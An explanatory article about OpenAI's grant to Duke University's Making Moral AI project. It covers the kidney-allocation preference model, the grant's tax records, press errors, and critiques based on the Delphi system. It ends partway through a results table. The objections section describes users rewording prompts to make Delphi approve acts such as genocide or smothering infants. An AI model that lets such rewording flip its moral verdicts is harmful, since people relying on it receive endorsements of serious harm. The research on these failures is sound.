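# OpenAI's grant to Duke University for predicting human moral judgments

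## How the Duke group learned to predict moral judgments before the grant

Making Moral AI is a Duke University research project that aims to develop algorithms that predict moral judgments, meaning people's verdicts on what is right or wrong, or on who ought to come first, in cases from medicine, law and business. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pays for it. Press accounts such as DevX's *Research explores moral GPS for ethical AI* put the funding at $1 million. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong leads the project, and his Duke faculty page dates the award from 2022 to 2026. By 2022 his group had worked on the problem for about seven years, and much of that work concerned which of two patients should get a kidney when only one is available.

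### The people and the lab

Sinnott-Armstrong holds a chair in practical ethics and has studied moral psychology for decades. His co-investigator, Jana Schaich Borg, is a neuroscientist and data scientist who came to the subject through work with clinical psychopaths and rats. She told the journalist Richard Sergay, who interviewed the group for the series *Stories of Impact*, that the psychopaths could nearly always tell her the right thing to do but then did not do it. The rats would give up something they wanted in order to spare another rat an electric shock.

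The two direct the Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab (MADLAB). According to the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *MADLAB* page, the lab studies how social, cultural, neurological and biological factors shape people's moral attitudes and decisions. Its members run surveys and experiments, record brain activity, and do ordinary philosophy.

Their collaborator Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, was at Duke during this period and later moved to Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. He lists those two affiliations in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), a study of the method's limits. Conitzer told Sergay that nobody leaves an ethics course with a formula for making decisions, but a programmer who has to write an algorithm needs one. Whatever the programmer writes will set some policy, so it is better to set it deliberately.

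The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded the group's work from 2015 to 2018. The Templeton World Charity Foundation then gave $205,147 for July 2018 to August 2020. Students did some of the research through Bass Connections, a Duke program of faculty-led teams. The program's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* lists Rachel Freedman, the first author of the group's main kidney study, among its undergraduates.

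### The method

Sinnott-Armstrong and the philosopher Joshua August Skorburg explained the thinking behind the method in their 2021 paper *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*.

The Duke group starts from two approaches that it thinks fail on their own. A top-down system begins with a principle and applies it to cases. But philosophers disagree about which principle to use, concepts like justice and autonomy are too vague to program, and a machine programmed to minimize suffering might calculate that killing everyone would achieve that goal. A bottom-up system begins with thousands of cases described in people's own words and finds patterns in them. It needs enormous amounts of data because any word might matter, and even if its predictions were accurate, they would not explain to a patient why someone else received a kidney.

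The group's hybrid method gets a list of morally relevant features from the public and uses machine learning to work out how people combine them. A morally relevant feature is a fact about a case, such as a patient's age, that people think should count for or against a choice. To find these features, the researchers ask people what should influence who gets a kidney and, separately, what should not, so that they know what to leave out of the model. They then merge duplicates, clarify vague answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants about the edited list.

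In the early surveys, the vast majority of respondents said that race, gender, religion, wealth and political beliefs should not affect who gets a transplant. Almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the transplant's likelihood of success should count. Respondents were divided on whether to consider criminal records, mental health and dependents.

Next the researchers need to know how much weight people give each feature. Asking people directly works badly, since they seem to be better at naming features than at reporting the weights. So the group uses preference elicitation, which means giving people a series of choices and estimating the weights from their answers. Each choice is a pairwise comparison, in which participants see two patients and pick which one should get the kidney. On the group's public website, participants could also choose to flip a coin, which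 helped the researchers learn which differences between patients they thought too small to matter.

The group then tests the model on new cases to check that it does more than reproduce answers it already has. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that a participant makes 30 to 50 choices, the computer fits a model to them, and the model predicts the same person's answers to ten cases outside the training set. The group tried this on visitors to a demonstration at a computer science conference. Sinnott-Armstrong said the predictions were better than chance but less accurate than the team had hoped.

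### The kidney exchange study

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) is the most complete worked example. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. For example, a husband may be unable to donate to his wife, and a sister to her brother. If the sister's kidney suits the wife and the husband's suits the brother, the donors can swap. Swaps can also run in a cycle through three or more pairs, and a large pool has far more possible combinations than a person could search, so exchanges use algorithms. The baseline algorithm in this study maximizes the number of transplants.

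Sometimes two solutions allow the same number of transplants. For example, one patient with blood type A may have a donor with type B, while two patients with type B have donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the other two, but not both, so one type B patient goes without a transplant. A standard algorithm selects one solution based on details of the software. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break such ties using the public's moral judgments.

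The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each for four attributes that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, was named 53 times as something to consider and 5 times as something to ignore, and general health 44 and 9 times. Dependents came fourth, with only 18 and 5, so the researchers kept the top three attributes.

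The Duke group gave each of three patient attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That made eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 participants judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
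|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that treats each comparison as a contest between two players. If profile *i* has score $p_i$ and profile *j* has score $p_j$, the probability that a randomly chosen participant prefers *i* is

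$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The 30-year-old with skin cancer who rarely drank scored 0.236, and the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103. The formula gives 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 0.70, so the model predicts that roughly seven in ten participants would favor the cancer patient. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling every score would not change the probabilities. Because the model fits 28 comparisons with eight scores, it cannot match every observed percentage exactly.

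Freedman and colleagues also estimated a version in which each profile's score depends only on its three attributes. The printed scores for this version seem to be in order of the profiles' ID numbers, while the table's rows are in order of rank. When the scores are realigned with the rows, they give the same ranking as the direct scores and show the weight of each attribute more clearly. Being 70 cuts a profile's score to about 9% of what it would otherwise be, heavy drinking to 13% and skin cancer to 29%.

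The algorithm runs twice to take the scores into account. The first run counts every transplant equally and finds the largest number of patients, *Q*, that the exchange can serve. The second run considers only solutions that serve at least *Q* patients and picks the one with the highest total score. If the two type B patients in the example are healthy and rarely drank, but one is 30 and the other 70, the younger one gets the kidney. The algorithm still serves three low-scoring patients over two high-scoring ones, because survey participants never had to weigh the number of patients against their profiles.

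This procedure produces a fixed preference even where participants were divided. By the formula, about 60% of participants would favor a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. In a tie between those two, the algorithm always picks the 30-year-old.

Freedman and colleagues then simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each algorithm. Both matched about 61.7% of the pairs that entered the pool. The standard algorithm matched patients with every profile at close to that rate, while the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match anyway, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor.

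The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the matches hardly changed. The matches therefore depended almost entirely on how the profiles were ranked, and very little on how strongly people preferred one profile to another.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public, two values for age are too few, and the participants had no expert to explain how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. The study is also a weaker test of prediction than the conference demonstration. The researchers fitted the scores to all 8,092 choices and held none back for testing, and the scores describe the participants as a group, so they don't show how one participant's values differ from another's.

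### From predicted to idealized judgment

Even a model that predicts a human judgment perfectly can reproduce its flaws. A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about a call that woke him at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others.

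The group ultimately wants to predict idealized judgment, the judgment a person would make if better informed, less confused and less partial. This was the purpose of the 2018 project. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* names ignorance, confusion and partiality as the defects that algorithms could help people avoid, and adds that humans must remain in the loop.

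Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg borrow the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice, who held that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. That is a claim about what people would think under better conditions, and researchers can test it by informing some of them. The same approach suggests an experiment for each defect:

- For ignorance, give participants different amounts of information about the patients and measure how far their choices move.
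- For confusion, describe the patients by three, six or nine features. If a feature carries great weight only when there are nine, the participant may have lost track.
- For partiality, leave out the features that people themselves reject, such as race. Other facts can stand in for race (a postal code, for example), so the researchers would also compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients get the kidney, and correct for any gap.

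The two philosophers say they had not tested all of these proposals. They also point out that in the confusion experiment, people might have a good reason to give a feature more weight in a complicated case, and the data may not distinguish this from confusion. That seems like a serious problem, because the correction depends on how well the researchers can tell a mistake from a considered view.

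They answer the worry about who decides what counts as a mistake by using each person's own standards. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that by "bias" he means a factor that you yourself think should not affect your decision. He and Skorburg treat idealized judgments as evidence about what is right, which a doctor can weigh along with everything else, but they don't claim that these judgments are true.

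Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer presented the proposal to a wider audience in their book *Moral AI and How We Get There*, which Penguin published in February 2024, during the OpenAI grant. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a program at the University of Texas, the book also uses kidney allocation to show how top-down and bottom-up approaches might be combined. In *Computer programs for moral advice*, Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026) break the proposal into five steps: survey people's moral views, elicit the weights they give to different considerations, idealize the resulting preferences, aggregate them into group judgments, and model the decision.

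Even well-informed, impartial people may disagree, which makes it hard to combine their judgments. Conitzer compared the problem to voting and pointed to social choice theory, the study of how to turn conflicting preferences into one decision. Sinnott-Armstrong was content to let communities differ. If people in North Carolina think a murder conviction should count against a patient and people in California do not, each state's hospitals could try their own policy and learn from the results. Schaich Borg said she was most nervous about representing everyone's views fairly.

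### The moral GPS

A moral GPS is an AI that advises people on moral choices and leaves the decision to them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare it to a navigation system, which drivers often follow against their own instincts because they know they are lost. Schaich Borg's slide presentation *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, which acknowledges OpenAI's funding, describes how such a tool would work. You train the model on your own judgments when you are calm and have time to think, inspect what it has learned, and correct it. Later, when you are under pressure, it shows you what you would think right if you were calm and flags decisions that do not match.

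The surgeon at 3 a.m. would have reason to be more confident if the model's prediction matched their own judgment, and reason to stop and perhaps call a colleague if it didn't. Sinnott-Armstrong also imagined a hospital committee with ten cases to settle in an hour. If the model's predictions match the members' first view on eight cases, they can spend the hour on the other two. They might decide that the model is wrong, in which case their verdict becomes new training data, or find that they had overlooked something.

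All this depends on people being willing to listen to a machine's moral advice. Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)* lists adoptability as one of the project's three main problems and leaves it for future work. Schaich Borg told Sergay that people with strong moral convictions may find it very hard to hear from a machine that the decision contradicts their own values, and that nobody yet knew the best way to present such advice. Her slides still describe the moral GPS as in development, with job applications and promotions among the decisions the group was extending its approach to.

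## The award in 2022 and its disclosure in November 2024

OpenAI's grant began on July 1, 2022, more than two years before the press reported it. Duke University's public entry for the award, *Making Moral AI*, gives that start date, an end date of June 30, 2026, and OpenAI LP as the funder. The entry doesn't give a dollar figure. OpenAI's tax returns do, but the returns for 2022 to 2024 account for only two-thirds of the $1 million.

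### The payments

In 2022 a nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., controlled the rest of OpenAI, including OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company that raised capital and hired staff. Each year the nonprofit files a Form 990, a public tax return for US nonprofits. It lists every US organization that received more than $5,000 in grants from the nonprofit, with the amount and a brief description of the purpose.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022) lists only two grants, $333,333 to Duke for "Research Support" and $30,000 to NYX Arts, a San Francisco company, for community engagement on the impact of AI. The 2023 return, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on November 13, 2024, again lists $333,333 to Duke but gives the purpose as "Research AI Morality". The 2024 return, which Altman signed a year later, lists 22 grants and none to Duke. Those 22 grants add up to the year's total,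 which leaves no unlisted amount that could include a payment to Duke.

| Year | Paid to Duke | Purpose entered | All grants by the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $333,333 | Research Support | $363,333 |
| 2023 | $333,333 | Research AI Morality | $2,641,712 |
| 2024 | none | none | $7,610,333 |

The 2022 entry does not name the project. Elsewhere in that return, OpenAI wrote only that it had partnered with Duke and other research organizations to sponsor studies of AI's impact. Still, the recipient and the year fit Making Moral AI, and because the 2023 entry is for the same sum, the two entries are very likely installments of one grant.

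The two payments total $666,666. A third payment of the same size would bring the total to $999,999, the closest that three equal whole-dollar payments can come to $1 million. None of the returns through 2024 shows a third payment, but they list only the nonprofit's own grants, so one of OpenAI's for-profit companies could have made one. In the 2023 return, OpenAI separately reported that those companies had given more than $15 million in grants and model-usage credits to nonprofits, researchers and others, but it did not itemize that money.

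It is also a little unclear which part of OpenAI made the award. Duke names the company, OpenAI LP, while the nonprofit reported both known payments as its own. Neither organization explains the difference.

A payment made in 2025 would appear in the return for that year. ProPublica's page of the nonprofit's filings, *Openai Inc*, went up to 2024 in a copy archived in January 2026. The 2025 return was very unlikely to be there yet, because Altman signed each of the previous two in mid-November of the following year. On that timing, he would sign the 2025 return in November 2026.

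A Duke entry in the 2025 return might not settle the matter, because by then OpenAI was funding other work at the university. Duke Today's *Duke Partners With OpenAI, Other Universities To Find Best Uses For AI* (2025) announced a partnership in metascience, the study of how science works, to find out how AI can speed up discovery. Deep Tech, the Duke program that runs the partnership, called for proposals on March 27 and chose four projects with the help of a faculty committee.

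The two programs are easy to confuse because Sinnott-Armstrong is involved in both. Deep Tech at Duke lists him as a team member on Consilience, a project that Brinnae Bent leads. Consilience is a voice-based AI system that helps researchers from different fields work together, for example by translating one field's jargon for another. The team planned to test it in a randomized trial with graduate students at a hackathon. Neither Consilience nor any of the other three projects involves predicting moral judgments.

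### The stated aim

Duke announced the Making Moral AI grant in *For Duke Researchers, Internal Seed Funding Yields a Robust Harvest*, an article about research groups that started with small sums from the university and then won larger outside grants. The Moral AI group was one of its three examples. According to the article, OpenAI's $1 million was for algorithms that can predict human moral judgments in medical, legal and business scenarios where morally relevant features conflict.

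Nearly anyone could predict which patient people will choose when every feature favors the same one. Prediction is harder when the features conflict, as in some of the kidney comparisons, where age favors one patient and drinking history favors the other. Cases in law and business can involve the same kind of conflict. A judge deciding a sentence, for instance, might weigh the seriousness of the crime against the offender's youth.

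Members of the group at Duke and at Duke Kunshan University in China had already written scenarios about uses of AI in medicine, law, business, education, the military and transportation, and had surveyed representative samples of Americans and Chinese about them. They planned a follow-up study to test explanations for the differences they found. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the group also won grants from Oxford University and the World Health Organization to apply its work to the fair distribution of ventilators and vaccines.

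The only predictive algorithm that Duke University lists among the group's tools is the one for kidney allocation. So the OpenAI grant, as described, was meant to extend a method from one kind of medical decision to much of medicine, and to law and business. That is a big step, because a kidney allocation case has an obvious set of options (the patients) and a fairly short list of features that people think relevant. It isn't clear that a legal or business dispute can be reduced to the same form.

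The article is undated, but it describes the OpenAI award as recent and the group's book as forthcoming, under the working title *Moral Questions About Artificial Intelligence*. The book came out in February 2024 as *Moral AI and How We Get There*. The article also mentions other awards from "this fall", so it probably dates from the fall of 2022 or 2023. In either case, Duke had made the grant public about a year or more before journalists found it in a tax return.

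Neither Duke's announcement nor OpenAI's returns explain what OpenAI wanted from the research. They mention no plan to use the algorithms in ChatGPT or another product and set no targets for accuracy. In its 2023 return, OpenAI described its partnership with Duke as one of several that sponsored "AI research and impact projects", a label that also covered journalism programs and a charity concerned with economic opportunity.

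### The story in November 2024

The technology news site TechCrunch reported the grant on November 22, 2024, nine days after Altman signed the 2023 return, and other outlets then repeated the story. According to B2B News' *OpenAI grants funding for ethical AI research* (2024), the return disclosed a grant to Duke researchers, and an OpenAI representative said the money was part of a three-year, $1 million commitment to work on "moral AI".

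Several outlets also drew on a Duke press release, probably the article about seed funding. eWeek's quotation from the release about the aim of the grant matches the article word for word. heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* mentions a university press release that, like the article, covered both the OpenAI money and the comparison between China and the United States. But the article gives neither the length of the grant nor the name Making Moral AI, so the press must have learned those details some other way.

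Accounts differ on what Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch. According to heise online, he replied that he was not allowed to talk about his work, which implies that someone had forbidden him to speak. ForkLog's *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality* reports that he declined to comment on the work's progress, which could be an ordinary refusal.

The tax returns don't show whether the grant required confidentiality. In its 2024 return, OpenAI said it may require a written agreement and periodic reports on how the recipient uses the money, depending on the grant. It did not mention confidentiality, and neither OpenAI nor Duke included the text of an agreement in these records. A researcher might also stay quiet for more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to discuss results before publication.

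Whatever the reason for the silence, it was about the content of the work, not the source of the money. Duke had announced the grant and listed it in a public database. Schaich Borg names OpenAI as a funder on the opening slide of her presentation about the moral GPS, along with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Bass Connections and the Duke provost's office. Some of the group's papers also credit OpenAI. eWeek wrote that information about the grant had not been publicized, although it had just quoted Duke's press release about the grant.

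### Errors in the coverage

Some outlets mistook an entry on OpenAI's tax form for the project's name. heise online and B2B News both give the title as "Research AI Morality", and ForkLog has "AI Morality Research". The entry is from a column listing the purpose of each grant, where OpenAI also wrote "Research to ensure AI Safety" for the Center for AI Safety and "Khanmigo for School Districts" for Khan Academy. The project's name at Duke is Making Moral AI, as eWeek correctly reported.

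Others presented the grant as new. AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024), published on December 23, reports that OpenAI "is awarding" the money. By then the grant was almost two and a half years old, and OpenAI had reported paying two-thirds of it. Presenting the grant as new changes what it seems to be a response to. eWeek placed it in the context of a growing public debate about AI ethics. But the grant began five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when very few people were asking a chatbot for moral advice, so it can't have been a reaction to that debate.

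heise online mistakenly reports that OpenAI was funding a professorship in moral AI for three years. Duke classifies the award as a research grant, and Sinnott-Armstrong already held his chair. My best guess is that someone misread a grant to a professor as a grant for a professorship. The article also describes the research as commissioned by OpenAI, but nothing in the records supports that either, and the Duke group had been working on the problem since 2015.

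heise online, ForkLog and B2B News report that the grant ends in 2025, while Duke University lists an end date of June 30, 2026. The 2025 date fits the three-year term that OpenAI's representative described, since three years from July 1, 2022 run to June 30, 2025. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the grant was later extended by a year. Funders often allow this without adding money, so that researchers can finish the work and spend the remaining funds. Duke's entry doesn't show when the university entered the 2026 date, and neither Duke nor OpenAI seems to have announced an extension, but 2025 was probably correct when TechCrunch published its story.

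### OpenAI's other grants

The Duke grant was large for the nonprofit at the time. The nonprofit gave away a total of $75,000 in 2021, according to the prior-year column of its 2022 tax return. The first payment to Duke was more than four times that. It made up 92% of the nonprofit's grants in 2022 and about a quarter of its spending that year.

In 2023 the nonprofit gave far more, and Duke's share fell to about 13%. New York University received the largest grant, $395,000 for work on ethics and journalism, and Duke and the Center for AI Safety tied for second. The biggest group of related grants was for "Democratic AI Inputs", which OpenAI described as experiments with democratic ways of choosing the rules for AI systems. Recipients included Harvard, the University of Washington and the company Energize AI, mostly with about $100,000 each. The entries with "democratic" in their stated purpose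 total $676,046, roughly a quarter of the year's grants. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI used a single description for its overseas grants.

Among the projects in the returns, the democratic experiments most resemble Making Moral AI, since both start from what ordinary people think. The experiments looked for a procedure for people to settle the rules for AI, and participants in such a procedure can argue with each other and change their minds. The Duke group, by contrast, mainly wanted to predict judgments about human decisions, such as which patient should get a kidney, and its method uses choices that participants make separately.

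By 2024 the nonprofit had shifted its grants to other subjects. Of the 22 grants in that year's return, 14 were for "Superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping AI systems under control once they are much more capable than people. These totaled $4,927,000, or 65% of the year's grant money. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley received $950,000 each, nearly as much in one year as OpenAI had promised Duke over three. Another $1 million went to the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI did not mention morality in the stated purpose of any grant that year.

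The Center for AI Safety received $333,333 in both 2023 and 2024. Duke's payments had followed the same pattern a year earlier, with about a third of a million dollars in each of two years. OpenAI's nonprofit may have had a habit of promising $1 million and paying it in three parts. If so, a third payment to Duke would have been due in 2024, but the nonprofit's return for that year lists the center's second payment and no third payment to Duke.

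## Objections to machine-predicted morality

TechCrunch doubted, in its November 2024 story on the grant, *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’*, that current technology could handle a concept as nuanced as morality. Its main example was Ask Delphi, a website that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI opened in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and received a moral verdict. According to TechCrunch, slightly rewording the situation was enough to make the system approve of almost anything, including smothering infants.

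### Learning words instead of morals

Delphi, the model behind the site, takes an almost purely bottom-up approach. It is a language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) built it from a general Google model that had already had extra training on common-sense questions. They trained that model again on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers. The situations came from older datasets, which drew heavily on Reddit forums. For each new situation, Delphi outputs a label (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

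Delphi's verdicts were counted as correct when they agreed with crowdworkers, and 92.8% were correct on Norm Bank situations that were not in its training data. The later paper *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4, which was not trained on the Norm Bank.

Many of the test cases were easy, though. One source dataset excluded divisive subjects such as capital punishment by design. A version of Delphi trained on only 0.1% of the data, roughly 1,400 examples, scored 86.9%. Some of Delphi's lead over GPT-3 probably came from training on the kind of answer the test required, because GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included sample questions and answers.

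Jiang and colleagues published many of Delphi's failures themselves. Practicing drums at 12:15 p.m. was "okay", but at 12:30 it was "rude". Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". Genocide "if it creates jobs" was also "okay". They explain that a harmless phrase that usually goes with good actions can flip the verdict on a terrible one. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives a milder example, in which spending $15 million on Christmas presents for your own children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. The institute added a disclaimer to Delphi's site within days.

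Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that the problems begin with the data, because one-line descriptions leave out most of what people would want to know about a real situation and many of the labels aren't moral judgments. For example, Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is correct health advice but not a moral judgment.

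The best evidence for Delphi is a test with 259 situations in which the researchers added context to a simple action. For example, killing a bear is wrong, killing it to save a child is okay, and killing it to please a child is wrong. Delphi's verdicts changed in the same direction as people's every time, and by the right amount in 74.5% of cases. A system that only matched words would be unlikely to do this. But the researchers wrote those situations, while many visitors to the website were trying to make Delphi fail, and a tool for real decisions would have to handle both kinds of input.

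In 2025, Jiang and colleagues tried to fix Delphi with a hybrid version. It splits a situation into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each, adds verdicts from ten general rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions that users had written to trick Delphi, but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

Duke's kidney models avoid this problem because their inputs are features such as age and number of drinks, so rephrasing the question can't change their predictions. But a person first has to turn each case into a list of features. If the group wanted to predict judgments about lawsuits or business disputes from written descriptions, it would face the same difficulty as Delphi.

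### Whose judgments the model predicts

A model trained on human judgments learns to predict the judgments of the people who supplied them, who in Delphi's case were mostly educated, white Americans. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested which values Delphi had learned by adapting standard psychological questionnaires into statements for it to accept or reject. Its answers favored personal autonomy over religion and community, and care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity, which is roughly what surveys find among young, liberal Americans. Delphi also accepted every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and none of those that allow harming someone for the greater good.

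Delphi's judgments about customs outside the United States were uneven. It labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which is sensible, but it also labeled eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where many people find it offensive.

Jiang and colleagues also checked Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. The researchers then had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. After they retrained Delphi, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.7%.

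Newer systems have a similar bias. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training mainly on English text biases a model toward Western values, and that this bias may persist when the model works in several languages. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' moral judgments match people's well in some languages and poorly in others.

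Researchers can fix part of this by asking a wider range of people, but they would still have to combine the answers, and Talat and colleagues think averaging is a mistake in principle. They recall a contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox and the average was almost exactly right. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. They argue that morality has no such answer to check against, and that the average opinion mostly reflects the status quo.

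Jiang and colleagues use nearly the same example, guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, to argue the opposite. If there are moral truths, averaging many judgments might get closer to them, and if there aren't, the average is still a first approximation of the morality that people share. The analogy seems weak to the extent that people share their errors. Guesses about marbles err in both directions, so averaging cancels out the errors, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most of the crowd holds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn about crowdworkers' shared biases.

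One objection is that conflicting judgments are useless as a starting point, but moral philosophers nearly always begin with conflicting intuitions, then revise both the intuitions and their general principles until the two fit. Delphi doesn't do that revising, but its contradictory training data doesn't rule out someone doing it.

For the Duke group, how much this objection matters depends on the model's use. A moral GPS can learn from one surgeon's choices and predict only that surgeon's choices, so it doesn't need to average across people. But a kidney exchange needs one policy for everybody, so who gets a transplant depends on who is surveyed and how their answers are combined.

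### Predicted judgment and correct judgment

Even a perfect prediction of people's moral judgments would not show whether those judgments are right. Talat and colleagues point to slavery, which many people once defended, and to hostility toward Roma, which a majority still holds in some parts of Europe. A model that learned from people with these views would reproduce them.

Delphi's creators reply that they are only describing people's moral judgments. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions by country since 1981 without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that outputs moral judgments sets norms whatever its makers intend.

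Much of this disagreement is about how the output is phrased. "It's wrong" reads as a verdict, whereas the Duke group's kidney model gives its predictions in a form that reads as a survey result, such as that seven in ten participants would choose the first patient.

The Duke group also wants to predict idealized judgment, meaning what people would think under better conditions. This would clearly help when people judge wrongly by their own standards, because it would correct the error without bringing in anyone else's values.

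Correcting for bias helps much less when a person's own standards are bad. Sinnott-Armstrong defines bias by those standards, so someone who believes, calmly and after reflection, that Roma patients should wait longer does not count as biased. Better information might change that person's mind, since prejudice often depends on false beliefs, but it might not. To rule the view out in advance, the researchers would have to apply a standard of their own, as Jiang and colleagues did when they counted every rejected human right as an error. That choice is defensible, but the researchers would then be making a moral judgment rather than predicting one.

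Predictions of idealized judgment are also harder to test. Researchers can check a prediction of someone's actual judgment by asking them, but they can't ask a perfectly informed and impartial version of that person. They can only make the person a little better informed or more impartial and see whether the answers move toward the prediction.

When Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on human rights, changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the share of statements it rejected from 1.3% to 0.2%. They take this as a sign that the model had learned the difference between how the world is and how people think it ought to be. But the new wording changed the question without improving the human judgments Delphi was trained on, and Delphi still rejected some rights for homeless people and people from North Korea.

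Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that idealized judgments are evidence about what is right. The objection does little to weaken that claim, but it would be decisive against a system that treated its predictions as settling what is right.

Talat and colleagues also worry that nobody would be accountable for such a system's verdicts. Crowdworkers don't control what a model does with their answers, and people can't argue with the model as they could with an official. Talat and colleagues prefer that models assist the people who make decisions. A moral GPS is meant to work that way. Delphi's creators are more cautious than the Duke group on this point, and wrote that people should not use their system for ethical advice.

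### Advice that changes the judgment

Leaving the decision to a person protects their judgment only if the advice doesn't replace it without their noticing. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by Chan, Doyle and colleagues from Duke's Moral AI Lab, describes a test of this with a fictitious AI. Participants answered 14 questions and then received a random assessment of their moral outlook. They were then shown 20 pairs of patients who needed a kidney and chose between the two in each pair.

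Participants who read that an AI had predicted they would care more about life expectancy then favored patients with higher life expectancy. The effects were stronger when the assessment supposedly came from "expert psychologists". In their paper's abstract, Chan and colleagues (2020) claim only "some evidence" of influence.

This is a problem for a moral GPS, which, like the invented assessment, tells people what they value. If people adjust their choices to fit a random description of their values, a surgeon's agreement with the model is weak evidence that the model is right. The error could also compound if a hospital committee's verdicts were used as new training data, as Sinnott-Armstrong imagined.

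Part of the reply is that an advice tool would be pointless if it never changed anyone's mind. The supposed psychologists had a stronger effect, which suggests that people defer to authority in general and not to AI in particular. It could help to have people commit to an answer before they see the prediction. Sinnott-Armstrong's committee would do this, and the surgeon at 3 a.m. could too, with some discipline.

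People may also resist advice when they most need it. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) reports that people's reactions to an AI's moral verdicts depend partly on whether the verdicts match their existing beliefs. This fits Schaich Borg's worry about people with strong convictions. The finding is also compatible with the Duke result, because a flattering or neutral claim about someone's values is easier to accept than a verdict that they are wrong.

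### How well general language models do

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When OpenAI's grant began a year earlier, predicting moral judgments had seemed to require a purpose-built model.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the model did so well because the scenarios resembled text in its training data. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to give them a very different meaning. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets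 to four models. One of these, Centaur, is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
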